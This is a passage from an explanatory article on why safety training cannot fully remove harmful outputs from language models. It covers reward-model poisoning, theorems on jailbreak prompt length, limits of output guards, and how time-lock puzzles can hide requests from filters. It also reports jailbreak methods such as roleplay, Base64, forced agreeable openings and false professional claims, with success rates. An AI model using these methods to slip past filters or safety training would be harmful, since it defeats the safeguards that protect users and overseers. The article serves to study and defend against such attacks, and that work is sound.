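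The researchers searched for wording that would fool each model and stopped when they found it, so the figures after rewording don't show how the models would do on random paraphrases. They also left out the pairs that a model got wrong at first, some of which rewording might have fixed. Some rewordings changed the tone of an answer. One calm reply to a person who drinks to feel better opened with "Wow" after rewording, and a human rater might have liked it less too.

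Searching for a reward model's weak points is a fair way to test it, because reinforcement learning also searches for answers that score highly. If a small change in wording can make a worse answer outscore a better one, training may teach the model to use that wording even if no one intends it.

The researchers traced many of the reversals to particular features inside the reward models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts a model's internal state into a long list of features, most of which are inactive at any time. For the Skywork Llama model, a classifier using these features could tell reworded pairs from originals 95% of the time, compared with 51%, about the same as guessing, for a classifier using the raw internal state.

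A correction based on the features restored 81% of the choices reversed by the added sentences, but only 21% of those reversed by rewording. The added sentences leave an obvious trace, while rewording spreads its effect over many small changes.

### Bad labels that spread to other subjects

The reward model in the earlier example misjudged only one type of answer. A real reward model's mistake on one subject can also spread to others. This resembles emergent misalignment, in which a language model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples starts to behave badly in unrelated situations.

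In October 2026, Puri and Prakash trained two Skywork reward models for *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, each on 1,000 pairs of answers giving either medical or financial advice, with the harmful answer labelled as the better one. In one pair, a parent asks what to do after a two-year-old's first seizure with a fever. The sound answer is that a doctor needs to see the child that day, and the harmful one is that there is usually no need to rush to the emergency department.

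The researchers then tested the models on 799 new pairs covering eight subjects, including law, careers, sport and relationships. The original reward models never preferred the harmful answer. The Llama-based model preferred it in 88% of pairs after the medical training. After the financial training, it did so in at least 90% of pairs in every subject.

They also trained the language models underlying these reward models on the same pairs, using supervised fine-tuning on the harmful answers or direct preference optimization on the full pairs. The table shows how often each model favoured the harmful answer across all eight subjects. The paper gives two figures for one of the cells, so the table includes both.

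| Base model and training subject | Language model before | After supervised fine-tuning | After direct preference optimization | Reward model after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, financial | 25% | 56% | 71% | 96% or 98% |
| Llama, medical | 25% | 54% | 67% | 88% |
| Qwen, financial | 23% | 47% | 31% | 96% |
| Qwen, medical | 23% | 46% | 30% | 92% |

The reward models changed much more, even though they started with a stronger preference for sound advice. The comparison isn't perfect because language models don't give scores, so Puri and Prakash counted a language model as favouring the answer to which it gave the higher probability per token. This doesn't measure how often the model would write such an answer. When they asked the language models eight open-ended questions, those trained with supervised fine-tuning gave misaligned answers only 1% to 8% of the time, and those trained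 with direct preference optimization gave none in 800 attempts.

A standard test might not have caught the change. On *RewardBench 2* (2025), a widely used benchmark for reward models, the Llama-based model's overall score fell from 83.8 to about 79, still higher than the unmodified Qwen-based model's score. The Llama-based model's safety score fell from 96 to 90 after the financial training and to 85 after the medical training. These scores also suggest that the models had learned to prefer plausible bad advice rather than every kind of harm.

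To see how much of the change came from the harmful labels, the researchers trained a control model on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers, with the more polite answer in each pair labeled as better. This training shrank the average gap between the scores of sound and harmful answers from 37 points to 3, although the sound answer usually still scored higher. Training on a narrow subject brought the scores close together regardless of the labels, so the harmful labels only had to shift them slightly to reverse the order. Accuracy measures only which answer scores higher, so it barely reflects the drop of more than 90% in the gap.

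The control model preferred the harmful answer in 9.5% of pairs. Puri and Prakash suspect this is because the polite answers in its training data were often vaguer and more reassuring, as harmful answers tend to be.

The researchers did not train a policy against any of the altered reward models, so the danger to a finished chatbot remains an inference. Most of their results also come from single training runs on reward models from one developer. The 1,000 consistently reversed labels resemble sabotage more than the scattered mistakes of ordinary raters.

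Developers reuse reward models like these. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open language model, used the unmodified version of the same Qwen-based reward model in its last stage of training. A tampered copy of a popular reward model could therefore affect many policies.

### Errors that do little harm

Not every mistake in a reward model makes the policy worse. In April 2026, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, classified errors by their effect on policy gradient training, the family of reinforcement learning methods that most developers use. In the simplest version of their model, training changes an answer's log-odds-like score inside the policy, called its logit, at the rate

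(probability of the answer) × (its reward − the policy's current average reward)

An error in the reward model's score is usually harmless if the score stays below the policy's current average, because training then makes the answer less likely. If a dangerous answer should get −1 and the reward model gives it −0.5, a policy whose average reward is already 0.3 will still move away from it.

Errors on very improbable answers also matter little, at least for a while, because the first factor in the formula is tiny. This softens the conclusion of the earlier example, which assumed that training continues until the policy has maximised its score. Under the formula, a harmful answer that starts at 0.1% takes about 76 times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 10% (with the safe answer at 90%), and one that starts at one in a million takes about 75,000 times as long. A developer would normally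 stop training long before then.

Shang and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If two reward functions differ only on answers that are improbable enough at the start, they lead to nearly the same policy after a limited amount of training. But the permitted probability shrinks exponentially as training gets longer, so the result holds only for short runs or extremely rare answers. It also covers only a single prompt. In a real model, answers share internal features, so raising the probability of one can raise that of another.

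"Harmless" here means only that the error doesn't change the result of training. If a harmful answer is so rare that a wrong score wouldn't promote it, a correct score won't suppress it quickly either. The answer may stay roughly as probable as it was before training, and rephrasing the request may make it much more likely.

Some errors in the reward model help training. Suppose the policy often gives a mediocre answer and rarely gives the best one. With correct rewards, it may first settle on the mediocre answer and then take very long to leave it. Scoring the mediocre answer too low avoids this. In safety training, the mediocre answer might be a vague refusal to a harmless question, and underrating it could help the policy find an answer that is both safe and useful. But giving a bad answer a middling score can delay training, even if that answer never gets the highest score.

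### Why test accuracy does not settle the matter

Two reward models with the same accuracy can therefore have very different effects. The one in the first example gets 0.2% of pairs wrong, and a policy that maximises its scores loses 1.8. Another might get the same share wrong but only by confusing safe answers worth 0.80 and 0.79, so a policy that maximises its scores would lose at most 0.01.

Shang and colleagues tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the true improvement of a policy trained with it. They trained four small language models with 13 different reward models each, using another reward model as the truth. The rank correlation between accuracy and improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. A revised measure that ignores errors unlikely to do harm usually predicted better, but still not well. Giving less weight to improbable answers did not consistently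 help, so errors on rare answers were probably not the main reason accuracy predicted poorly. These experiments used general instructions rather than harmful requests.

A reward model's score also depends heavily on the test questions. The Skywork Llama model that got 62% of Anthropic's harmlessness pairs right scored 96% on the safety part of *RewardBench 2*, although that part is harder to pass by guessing. Some of the difference probably comes from the Anthropic labels, since crowdworkers often had to choose between two poor answers and did not always agree.

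Accuracy is still worth improving. *RewardBench 2* found that accuracy predicts results well for best-of-n sampling, and it describes a good score as necessary but not sufficient for RLHF. *CleanRM* (2026) compared ordinary reward models with ones trained to correct for wrong labels. Every correction method it tested made the resulting policies safer. Its own method raised a Qwen policy's safety score on one benchmark by 80%, from 0.29 to about 0.52.

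For the same reason, a reward model that worked well for one policy may not be safe for another. If a starting model gives the unusual harmful answer once in a million attempts, a short training run will probably leave it rare. A starting model that gives it 10% of the time could learn to prefer it from the same scores. *RewardBench 2* therefore advises developers to copy the training method of the highest-scoring reward model and adapt it to their own policy, rather than simply download the model.

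## Why making harmful outputs unlikely does not remove them

Even if the reward model scored every answer correctly, the trained policy would still be able to produce some harmful answers. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the original model changes the probability of each answer, and the size of each change can be calculated from the exact solution to the training objective.

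### The best policy under the training objective

Training maximises the policy's average reward minus λ times its divergence from the starting model. For a single prompt, let π₀(y) be the starting model's probability for answer y and r(y) the reward for that answer. The best policy is

π\*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / λ) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / λ) over all answers. Dividing by Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

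The derivation in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) takes only a few lines. Solving the formula for the reward gives r(y) = λ ln(π\*(y) / π₀(y)) + λ ln Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

λ ln Z − λ × D(π ‖ π\*)

Z does not depend on the policy being trained, and a divergence is never negative. The objective is therefore highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only if π equals π\*. *EXACT* (2026) derives the same unique solution using Lagrange multipliers instead.

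We can check this with the student's email from the first section. The polite answer starts with a probability of 30% and a score of 2, the other answer has a score of 0, and λ is 1, so Z is 0.3 × e² + 0.7 = 2.92. The polite answer's new probability is 2.22 / 2.92 = 76%, and the value of the best policy is ln 2.92 = 1.07, as before.

The formula multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by a positive number, so any answer that was possible before training is still possible afterwards, however low its reward. The best policy therefore has the same support as the starting model, meaning that both give a probability above zero to the same set of answers.

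Suppose the starting model gives a harmful answer to some dangerous request 20% of the time, every safe answer scores 8 points more than every harmful one, and λ is 1. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an 8-point gap means that raters pick the safe answer about 2,981 times for each time they pick the harmful one. The odds of a harmful answer fall from 0.25 to 0.25 × e⁻⁸, or about 1 in 12,000. If users send the request a million times, the model still gives about 84 harmful answers.

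Reducing the probability of a harmful output to one in a billion would take a score gap of about 19 points, and reducing it to zero would take an infinite gap or a λ of zero. With λ at zero, the best policy gives only the highest-scoring answers and has no protection against the reward model's mistakes.

The objective's value is slightly higher when the policy keeps a very small probability of the harmful answer than when it removes the answer entirely, because the drift penalty rises steeply as a probability approaches zero. In this example, a policy that never gave the harmful answer would have a value less than 0.0001 points below the best possible. A developer who could remove the remaining probability by some other method would therefore lose almost nothing by doing so.

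The formula applies to each prompt separately, so the reduction depends on the reward gap for that prompt. If a user puts the same request inside a story, and the reward model scores the safe answers only 1 point higher, the harmful share falls only from 20% to 8%.

### Where real models depart from the formula

The derivation assumes that training can set the probability of every answer to every prompt independently. A real model produces all its answers from the same fixed set of weights, so it may be unable to represent the best policy. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) makes this point about direct preference optimization, which relies on the derived formula. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) reports that direct preference optimization generally has no closed-form solution when raters' choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

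Reinforcement learning also tends to concentrate probability more than the formula implies. If two answers get the same reward, the best policy keeps the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. But *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) notes that models trained on tasks with checkable answers become less varied. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) offers one explanation, finding that both rewarding and penalising a token tend to push probability towards whichever token was already the most likely. This should make harmful answers even rarer than the formula predicts when the most likely token begins a refusal, but it could make them more common than predicted when that token begins a harmful answer.

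In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) measured how much training can reduce a model's ability to produce answers it could give before. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning questions, usually drawing thousands of answers to each. One trained model solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed to solve 175 that the starting model had. On a task about counting legs, training raised success on the first attempt from 4% to 28%. With 1,024 attempts, though, the starting model solved 40% of the questions and the trained model only 30%. Training made these correct answers harder to produce, and developers would want safety training to have the same effect on harmful answers.

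Safety training does not make the probability of any output exactly zero. A language model computes a finite score for every token and exponentiates the scores to get probabilities, so every token has a positive probability. As Wu and colleagues point out, every finite answer that the generation rules allow therefore has a positive probability too. Even a model trained only on nursery rhymes would give a positive probability to instructions for making a nerve agent, so it is not very informative to know only that a model gives harmful answers a positive probability.

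Wu and colleagues suggest considering how likely a harmful answer is over a realistic number of attempts. If each answer is harmful with probability h, the chance of at least one harmful answer in n attempts is 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ. If h is 1 in 12,000, that chance is 8% for 1,000 attempts and more than 98% for 50,000.

Many systems also block rare answers by sampling only from the most likely next tokens and excluding the rest. If every harmful answer to a prompt must begin with a token that the model gives a 1 in 12,000 chance, this cut-off removes them all. A different prompt can still lead to harmful answers if it raises that token's probability above the cut-off.

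A probability above zero is therefore a problem mainly if some input can raise it. A model that gave a harmful answer one time in a million, whatever the input, would lack absolute completeness. But it would have worst-case completeness at a bound of one in 100,000, and most developers would be very happy with it.

### How a prompt could bring back a rare behaviour

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove that under certain assumptions such an input always exists. They call their framework Behavior Expectation Bounds. It gives every sentence a behaviour score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and treats the model as a mixture of two text generators, one ill-behaved and one well-behaved:

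P = α × P₋ + (1 − α) × P₊

The theorem depends on three quantities:

- α is the weight of the ill-behaved component before the model has read any prompt.
- β measures how different the components are. When the ill-behaved component writes text, the logarithm of the ratio between its own probability for the next sentence and the other component's is more than β on average.
- γ is a negative number. The ill-behaved component's average score is at most γ after every possible prompt.

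A prompt s changes the balance between the two components according to Bayes' rule:

odds of the ill-behaved component = α / (1 − α) × P₋(s) / P₊(s)

Each sentence typical of the ill-behaved component multiplies these odds by about e^β. If β is 5 and α is one in 66 million, each such sentence multiplies the odds by about 148, so after four of them the odds are 7 to 1 in favour of the ill-behaved component. The model then continues the text mostly as that component would.

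Theorem 1 turns this into a prompt length. For any small ε, some prompt brings the model's average score below γ + ε, and its length in sentences is

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

with natural logarithms. Wolf and colleagues estimate that log 1/α is between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20 for the models they studied. Taking ε as 0.1 and the rarest component, with log 1/α at 30, the sum in brackets is 33.7. The prompt then needs about seven sentences if β is 5 and two if it is 20, even though the component starts with a weight of about one in 11 trillion.

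A low average score also implies frequent bad behaviour. If γ is −0.8 and ε is 0.1, the average is below −0.7. No sentence can score less than −1, so at least 70% of the model's next sentences must have negative scores.

Making the ill-behaved component rarer only slightly lengthens the prompt an attacker needs, because that length depends on the logarithm of α. Making the component 1,000 times rarer adds 6.9 to the sum, or 1.4 sentences when β is 5. Generating n answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds only log n to the sum. Fixed safety instructions at the start of the conversation help more, because the attacker's prompt must grow in proportion to their length. The model's own well-behaved replies during a conversation also increase the amount the attacker must write. Sampling only the most likely tokens does not help, because the attacker's prompt makes the ill-behaved component's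 words the most likely ones.

Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B Chat, a 2023 model from Meta, using personality traits such as agreeableness. They could not extract an ill-behaved component from the model, so they used a copy fine-tuned to behave badly as a proxy. They then prompted the original with text sampled from the copy. The longer the prompt, the more closely the original's distribution matched the copy's. The fitted curve predicted that the original would begin to behave badly after about three sentences, and it did so at roughly that point. A standard safety instruction delayed the change by about one sentence.

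The test shows that a few sentences of bad behaviour in a prompt can lead a chat model to behave the same way. It is weaker evidence that the model is a mixture, because the researchers treated the original chat model as the well-behaved component when they estimated β but as the whole mixture when they tested the prompts, and it can't be exactly both. A disagreeable tone is also much easier to copy from a prompt than working instructions for a weapon, which depend on information the model must already have learned.

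The estimated β was about five times larger for the chat version of Llama 2 than for the pretrained version. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to tell apart from good behaviour. If the sum in brackets stayed the same, a fivefold rise in β would cut the required prompt to a fifth of its length. The sum would have to grow fivefold to cancel this effect.

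### Does the bad component stay bad?

Assuming a mixture is not restrictive, since anyone can split a probability distribution into two components. The stronger assumption is that one component stays bad after every prompt. People who write hateful posts presumably also write ordinary shopping lists, but the assumption requires the ill-behaved component to score below γ even when a user asks for a shopping list.

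A weaker assumption is enough for this argument. The prompts come from the ill-behaved component, so that component only has to keep behaving badly after text like its own.

The training formula does not guarantee even this weaker condition. A model might begin one answer in 12,000 with a harmful sentence but always correct itself in the next sentence. Harmful sentences would then have a nonzero probability, but no part of the model would keep behaving badly for long enough for a prompt to bring it out. Wolf and colleagues say that, within their framework, prompts can trigger any behaviour that a model has a nonzero chance of showing, but this holds only if the behaviour comes from a component that persists.

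The theorem also assumes that the two components stay equally distinguishable as the text gets longer. If the ill-behaved component's sentences become more like the other's, each new sentence shifts the odds less, so the prompt has to be longer. Wolf and colleagues extend the theorem to cases where the difference fades slowly.

Applying the formula for ideal preference training to both components of a mixture gives another mixture, with a smaller α that is still above zero. The training also shifts the ill-behaved component towards the least bad of its own answers. Whether that component still scores below γ after every relevant prompt depends on the rewards, and therefore on whether the training included situations where the model had already started to misbehave.

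If training did remove the component, α would be zero, log 1/α would be infinite, and the theorem would no longer give a prompt length. It would also give no prompt length if training taught the component to recover. Neither case would prove the model safe, because something else could still make it fail. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) reports a similar case, in which its impossibility theorems about defences that wrap around a model did not apply to GPT-5-Mini. Researchers had mapped how several models respond as prompts become more indirect and appeal more to authority. GPT-5-Mini never exceeded the chosen threshold for unsafe behaviour anywhere on that map, but the map has only two dimensions and leaves out most prompts.

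### Counting harmful answers instead

In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) reach a similar conclusion without assuming a persistent bad component. They split a prompt into a concept, such as a tutorial on making a cake, and a query, the wording around it. They assume the concept determines which answers are possible, while the wording only changes their probabilities.

They also assume that safety training leaves the harmful answers from pretraining in place, and they attribute this to the drift penalty. As evidence, they cite earlier work in which researchers got harmful answers from safety-trained models just by changing how the models sampled tokens. This does the reverse of the cut-off described above, and anyone who controls the sampling settings can do it.

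In their model, a prompt counts as a jailbreak if the total probability of harmful answers reaches a threshold p. The attacker can reword the request enough to move the model's distribution over answers by a distance of at most ε. The chance that such an attacker finds a jailbreak is then at least

1 − c × (1 − Φ(a))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The number a grows with the attacker's reach and with the proportion of possible answers that are harmful. The factor c measures how strongly training concentrates models in the safest region, compared with spreading them evenly over all possible distributions. The chance is over the different models that training might have produced, not over an attacker's repeated attempts.

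Su and colleagues expect a to be large, because the possible harmful answers to a dangerous request far outnumber the safe ones any team could write by hand. That matters less if c is large too. If 1 − Φ(a) is one in a million and c is a million, the formula guarantees only that the chance is at least zero. Safety training aims to make c large, but Su and colleagues don't measure c for a real model. Their theorem shows that training must concentrate the model very strongly to be safe, but not that it fails to do so.

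Su and colleagues also specify less about what the attacker has to write than Wolf and colleagues, who construct the prompt and bound its length. Su and colleagues assume an attacker with a certain reach and leave open how much work it takes to achieve that reach.

Because of their account of the drift penalty, they change how it is measured for harmful prompts. They measure drift from the starting model's answers to a safer version of the prompt, which can be just the original with a request for ethical standards in front. In the formula, this replaces π₀ with a distribution that already favours safe answers. If the safer prompt lowers the starting share of harmful answers from 20% to 1%, the final share in the earlier example is about 1 in 295,000 instead of 1 in 12,000.

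They tried this with direct preference optimization on a publicly available model. The table shows the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer, averaged over plain requests and ten kinds of attack. HarmBench and AdvBench are collections of harmful requests.

| Model | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 44.5% | 40.1% |
| Ordinary training | 42.0% | 28.4% |
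| Training with the safer reference | 37.0% | 20.9% |

Helpfulness was 6.6 on a ten-point benchmark, slightly below the 6.8 from ordinary training but above the original 6.3. The improvement in safety is real but fairly modest, which fits the theory that a better reference makes harmful answers less likely without removing them.

### Could a guard catch everything that is left?

If training leaves some harmful answers possible, a developer can have another program check each answer before the user sees it. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (November 2026) worked out when such a guard can be perfect. They call a guard exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. Either condition is easy to meet alone, by blocking everything or passing everything, but meeting both is difficult.

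Their theorem concerns a model that can produce every finite string. A computer can run an exact guard for such a model if and only if the rule about forbidden outputs is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always finishes and correctly reports whether an output breaks the rule.

If an algorithm can decide the rule, a guard can run it. Conversely, suppose someone has an exact guard and wants to know whether a particular string is forbidden. They go through all combinations of prompts and random seeds until the model produces that string. The search must end because the model can produce every string. They then give the guard the string and the prompt that produced it, and the guard classifies the string correctly. The search and the guard together form an algorithm that decides the rule.

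If a rule is undecidable, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes, because a guard that made only finitely many could be corrected with a finite list of exceptions, which would make the rule decidable. A guard that lets nothing forbidden through must therefore block infinitely many permitted outputs.

An algorithm can check whether an output contains a banned phrase, but no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it would delete a user's files. For any program Q, one can write a new program that runs Q in isolation and deletes the files once Q finishes. The new program is harmful only if Q finishes, so a filter that classified every program correctly could be used to determine whether any given program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for all programs.

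Amer and colleagues also prove the theorem's counterpart for messages that cause harm through their reader, but only for an imaginary reader with unlimited time and memory who exactly carries out any program encoded in the message. The result does not cover harm caused by persuading or instructing real people, which is the focus of most safety training.

The researchers acknowledge that the theorem implies little for deployed systems. Real models have a maximum answer length, so they can produce only finitely many strings. A finite set of forbidden strings is always decidable, so an exact guard exists for any fixed length. But no single algorithm can produce the right guard for every length, and the theorem does not establish how much computing resources such a guard would need.

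The theorem also puts no lower limit on average error. For any pattern of use, some finite set of outputs accounts for, say, 99.9% of what the model produces. If someone correctly sorted that set into permitted and forbidden outputs, a guard could pass the permitted ones and block everything else. It would never pass a forbidden output, and it would block a permitted one less than 0.1% of the time.

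A low average error rate gives little assurance of safety when attackers choose the outputs. Suppose one use in 1,000 is an attack, one attack in ten gets a forbidden output past the guard, and each success does $10,000 of damage. The expected loss is then at least $1 per use, even if the guard makes no errors on the other uses.

For some rules, including the one about harmful programs, no algorithm can list all the permitted outputs. Even without a guard, a model that never breaks such a rule must therefore leave out infinitely many permitted outputs, which makes it less useful. However, every real model already leaves out infinitely many strings because of its length limit.

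Sometimes a developer can avoid the problem by checking actions instead of text. A monitor can stop a running program just before it deletes a file, without predicting whether it ever will. This works if the monitor can observe and block every action and the harm lies in the action itself, so it does not help when the harm is a chatbot's text.

### When an exact guard would cost too much

A rule can be decidable and still take too much computation to check. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that have less computing time than the model they protect. Developers usually want such filters because one as powerful as the model would take as much computation to run, and they would have to ask whether it was safe too.

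Their main proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. In the best-known version, the solver has to square a number t times in a row, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a large number n. As far as anyone knows, the solver can't skip steps or share the work among many computers. The maker knows the two prime factors of n, which allow a shortcut. If t is a billion, the solver needs a billion squarings, while the maker needs perhaps a few thousand.

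An attacker can lock a harmful request in a time-lock puzzle and encode it in the seemingly random word choices of an innocent text. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and answer the request, but the filter does not. No algorithm as fast as the filter can reliably distinguish the text from ordinary prompts. Assuming that time-lock puzzles are secure, Ball and colleagues prove that for every sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there are an attacker and a model for which this attack works.

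The weak point is the model, which the researchers built to look for hidden puzzles and obey what it finds. They concede that its behaviour may be contrived, but reply that in cryptography, weaknesses that first looked artificial have often led to real attacks. The theorem rules out any filtering method that works for every possible model. It does not show that anyone could attack a chatbot this way if the chatbot has never learned to decode such texts.

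Checking answers instead of prompts runs into the same difficulty. For any model, Ball and colleagues construct a second model and a standard of harm by which the second model's outputs are harmful. No efficient filter can tell these outputs from the first model's, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. This standard of harm is also artificial, because whether a text counts as harmful depends on the message locked inside it.

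Ball and colleagues conclude that judgment has to be part of the model and can't be left to an external filter. This supports some kind of safety training, but it doesn't show that preference-based training gives the model that judgment.

### An experiment with limited filters

In a July 2026 experiment, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay tried to measure how much harmful output remains when a developer adds filters to safety-trained models (*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*). They sent models cybersecurity requests framed to look harmless, along with unsafe prompts from a public dataset. Each filter could query the model 1, 4, 16 or 64 times per prompt and then had to select one of its answers. The table shows the share of selected answers that the researchers counted as harmful, for the filter that usually did best.

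| Model | 1 query | 16 queries | 64 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 42% | 28% | 26% |
| Nemotron Super, 70B | 31% | 18% | 15% |
| Nemotron 3 Super, 120B | 24% | 12% | 9% |

Dutt and colleagues call this a "harm floor", a level of harm that more filtering does not remove. Their grading method makes that hard to conclude. A program labelled the answers by looking for signs such as step-by-step instructions, exploit terminology and refusal phrases. It could flag a sound explanation of how to defend a server, which can contain the first two signs, and miss a dangerous answer written in plain language. The remaining 9% could be real harm, false alarms or both, and the researchers acknowledge that no human checked the labels.

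The filter also chose answers by keywords, so it missed much the same things as the grader. This makes the remaining 9% harder to interpret. If each answer from the largest model had an independent 24% chance of being harmful, and the filter could identify a safe one, the chance that all 16 answers were harmful would be about one in ten billion. The remaining harmful answers must have come mainly from prompts where nearly every answer counted as harmful, or where the filter and the grader disagreed about which answers were safe.

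The rates also may not have reached a floor. All three were still falling between 16 and 64 queries, and the largest model's fell by a quarter. A filter that could refuse when every candidate looked bad might have done much better, though it would also have refused more harmless requests.

The researchers also prove a general version of the support result. If training multiplies the probability of every harmful answer by a positive number, the total probability of a harmful answer stays above zero. They only sketch proofs of their stronger claim, that limited filters must leave a fixed amount of harm.

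### Which senses of completeness are ruled out

The table sets the results against the four senses of completeness from the first section.

| Result | What it rules out | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Training formula | Absolute completeness | Finite rewards, a drift penalty, and no cut-off for rare tokens |
| Wolf and colleagues | Worst-case completeness at any low bound | A bad component that persists |
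| Su and colleagues | Worst-case completeness for most models that training might produce | Training that does not concentrate models strongly enough in the safest region |
| Amer and colleagues | Absolute completeness without blocking any permitted output | An undecidable rule and outputs of unlimited length |
| Ball and colleagues | Worst-case completeness from a cheap filter that works on every model | Secure time-lock puzzles |
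| Dutt and colleagues | Nothing, because it is a measurement | Keyword grading |

None of the theorems rules out average completeness, even at a very strict bound. A model could satisfy the training formula and contain a persistent bad component, yet produce a harmful output in only one in a billion ordinary conversations, because hardly anyone would type the sentences that trigger it.

Safety training can still make harmful outputs hard to obtain, at least in some cases. Theorem 1 bounds the length of a prompt that works, but not the effort needed to find one. Wolf and colleagues found their prompts by fine-tuning a copy of the model. An attacker can do this with open weights, but not with a model that is available only through a website. In the second case, the difficulty depends on whether ordinary people can think of suitable prompts unaided.

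## How framing and roleplay weaken a refusal

Ordinary users began to find jailbreaks soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and many of their methods required no technical skill. They asked the model to play a character, put the request inside a story, or gave a professional reason for it. By April 2023, a website was collecting such prompts and ranking them by user votes. These prompts often state the dangerous request openly, so they must work by some means other than hiding what the user wants.

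### Conflicting goals and uneven coverage

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two causes of jailbreaks. Competing objectives arise because training rewards a model for following instructions and continuing text naturally as well as for being safe, and a prompt can make these goals conflict. Mismatched generalization arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of input than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in a form it never learned to refuse.

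"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" tested 30 jailbreak methods on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. One method told the model to begin its answer with an agreeable opening. GPT-4 then gave harmful answers to 22% of requests, compared with 6% for a control version with a different opening. This fits the paper's account of competing objectives, in which a model's training to follow instructions and produce likely text conflicts with its safety training. The instruction is harmless in itself, but once the model has obeyed it, a refusal no longer follows naturally.

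Another method was to write the request in Base64, which encodes text as what looks like random letters and digits. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't read it, but the more capable GPT-4 could and gave harmful answers 34% of the time, as mismatched generalization predicts.

Fiction can weaken a refusal for two reasons. Novels in the pretraining data contain villains who explain their plans, so a harmful passage can be the natural continuation of a story. Most requests for stories are harmless, and raters reward the model for writing good ones. If the safety data consists mainly of plain requests, the model has had little training in what to leave out of a story.

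A prompt that assigns the model a persona (a character to speak as) adds an instruction to stay in character, so refusing looks like a failure to follow instructions. Claiming a professional purpose makes a full answer look more helpful. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) lists claims of educational or research use under competing objectives. Safety training may also have included too few examples of either framing.

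When a user spreads a request gradually over many messages, no single message has to resemble the requests in the safety data. The model's earlier answers also become part of its prompt, and pretraining taught it to continue in the same way. The mixture theorem of Wolf and colleagues describes an extreme version of this, in which each bad sentence makes the next more likely.

Developers can train a model to resist a particular framing, but this may not help it resist others. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful roleplay. Every roleplay attack they tried on it failed, including one that worked on 75% of requests with GPT-4. But Claude also refused a harmless control request under the same roleplay prompts. For every harmful request in the main test set, at least one other attack succeeded against Claude.

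Wei and colleagues argue that larger models and more data will not remove either cause, because the training objective trades safety against staying close to the pretrained model, and each new ability gives users another way to write a request. They could test this only indirectly because they had no access to the models' internals.

### Facts the model cannot check

Sometimes the framing determines whether an answer is harmful. A nurse may need to know how much of a common painkiller is dangerous, and someone planning to hurt another person could send the same message. The model must then treat the two senders alike. More safety training can't help it tell them apart, because the prompt doesn't contain the information it would need.

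Suppose 1,000 people send the same message and 10 of them would misuse the answer. Always refusing turns away 990 people with good reasons, while always answering helps the 10. Answering is better if a misused answer does less than 99 times as much damage as a wrong refusal. That is probably true when the answer is a warning printed on a product's packet. Nerve agent instructions would do so much damage if misused that a model should refuse even if almost every sender were honest.

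A stated profession helps a model judge a request only if legitimate senders and those who intend misuse state one at different rates. Suppose the odds that a sender intends misuse are 1 to 99, and that 80% of legitimate senders state a profession but only 10% of those who intend misuse do. Among senders who state one, the odds of misuse are then 1 to 792. If those who intend misuse learn that the claim works and 80% of them start making it, the odds return to 1 to 99. A model that is more likely to comply after such a claim therefore gives people a reason to make it falsely.

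Some failures occur even when the model has enough information to refuse. For example, working instructions for a weapon are just as usable when a fictional chemist recites them, so a model can recognise them as dangerous without knowing anything about the user.

### Training that acts mainly on the first few words

Refusals tend to begin with one of a few stock phrases. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama 2 7B Chat began 96% of its responses to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

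The pretrained version of the model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers 69% of the time. Forcing its answers to start with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced that share to 2%. The model had already learned in pretraining how a text that begins this way usually continues.

Safety training can achieve most of its effect by changing how answers begin. Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained and pretrained models token by token on harmful answers and found that the probabilities they assigned differed most over the first few tokens. They call this shallow safety alignment.

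The probability of a harmful answer is the probability that the model begins to comply times the probability that it then completes the answer. Suppose a trained model begins to comply with a dangerous request once in 10,000 attempts, and then completes a harmful answer 90% of the time. The total probability is 0.009%. If a framing raises the chance of a compliant opening to 50%, the total rises to 45%.

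The ideal training formula from the previous section would not leave this weakness. If answers that return to a refusal score 8 points higher than harmful ones and λ is 1, a model that continued harmfully after a bad opening 90% of the time before training should do so only 0.3% of the time afterward.

In real training, the model learns from a limited number of its own answers. Of 30,000 answers to dangerous requests, only about three would have the bad opening, so the model gets almost no practice at recovering from it. Human-written sample answers don't provide that practice either, because nobody naturally writes half a harmful answer and then refuses.

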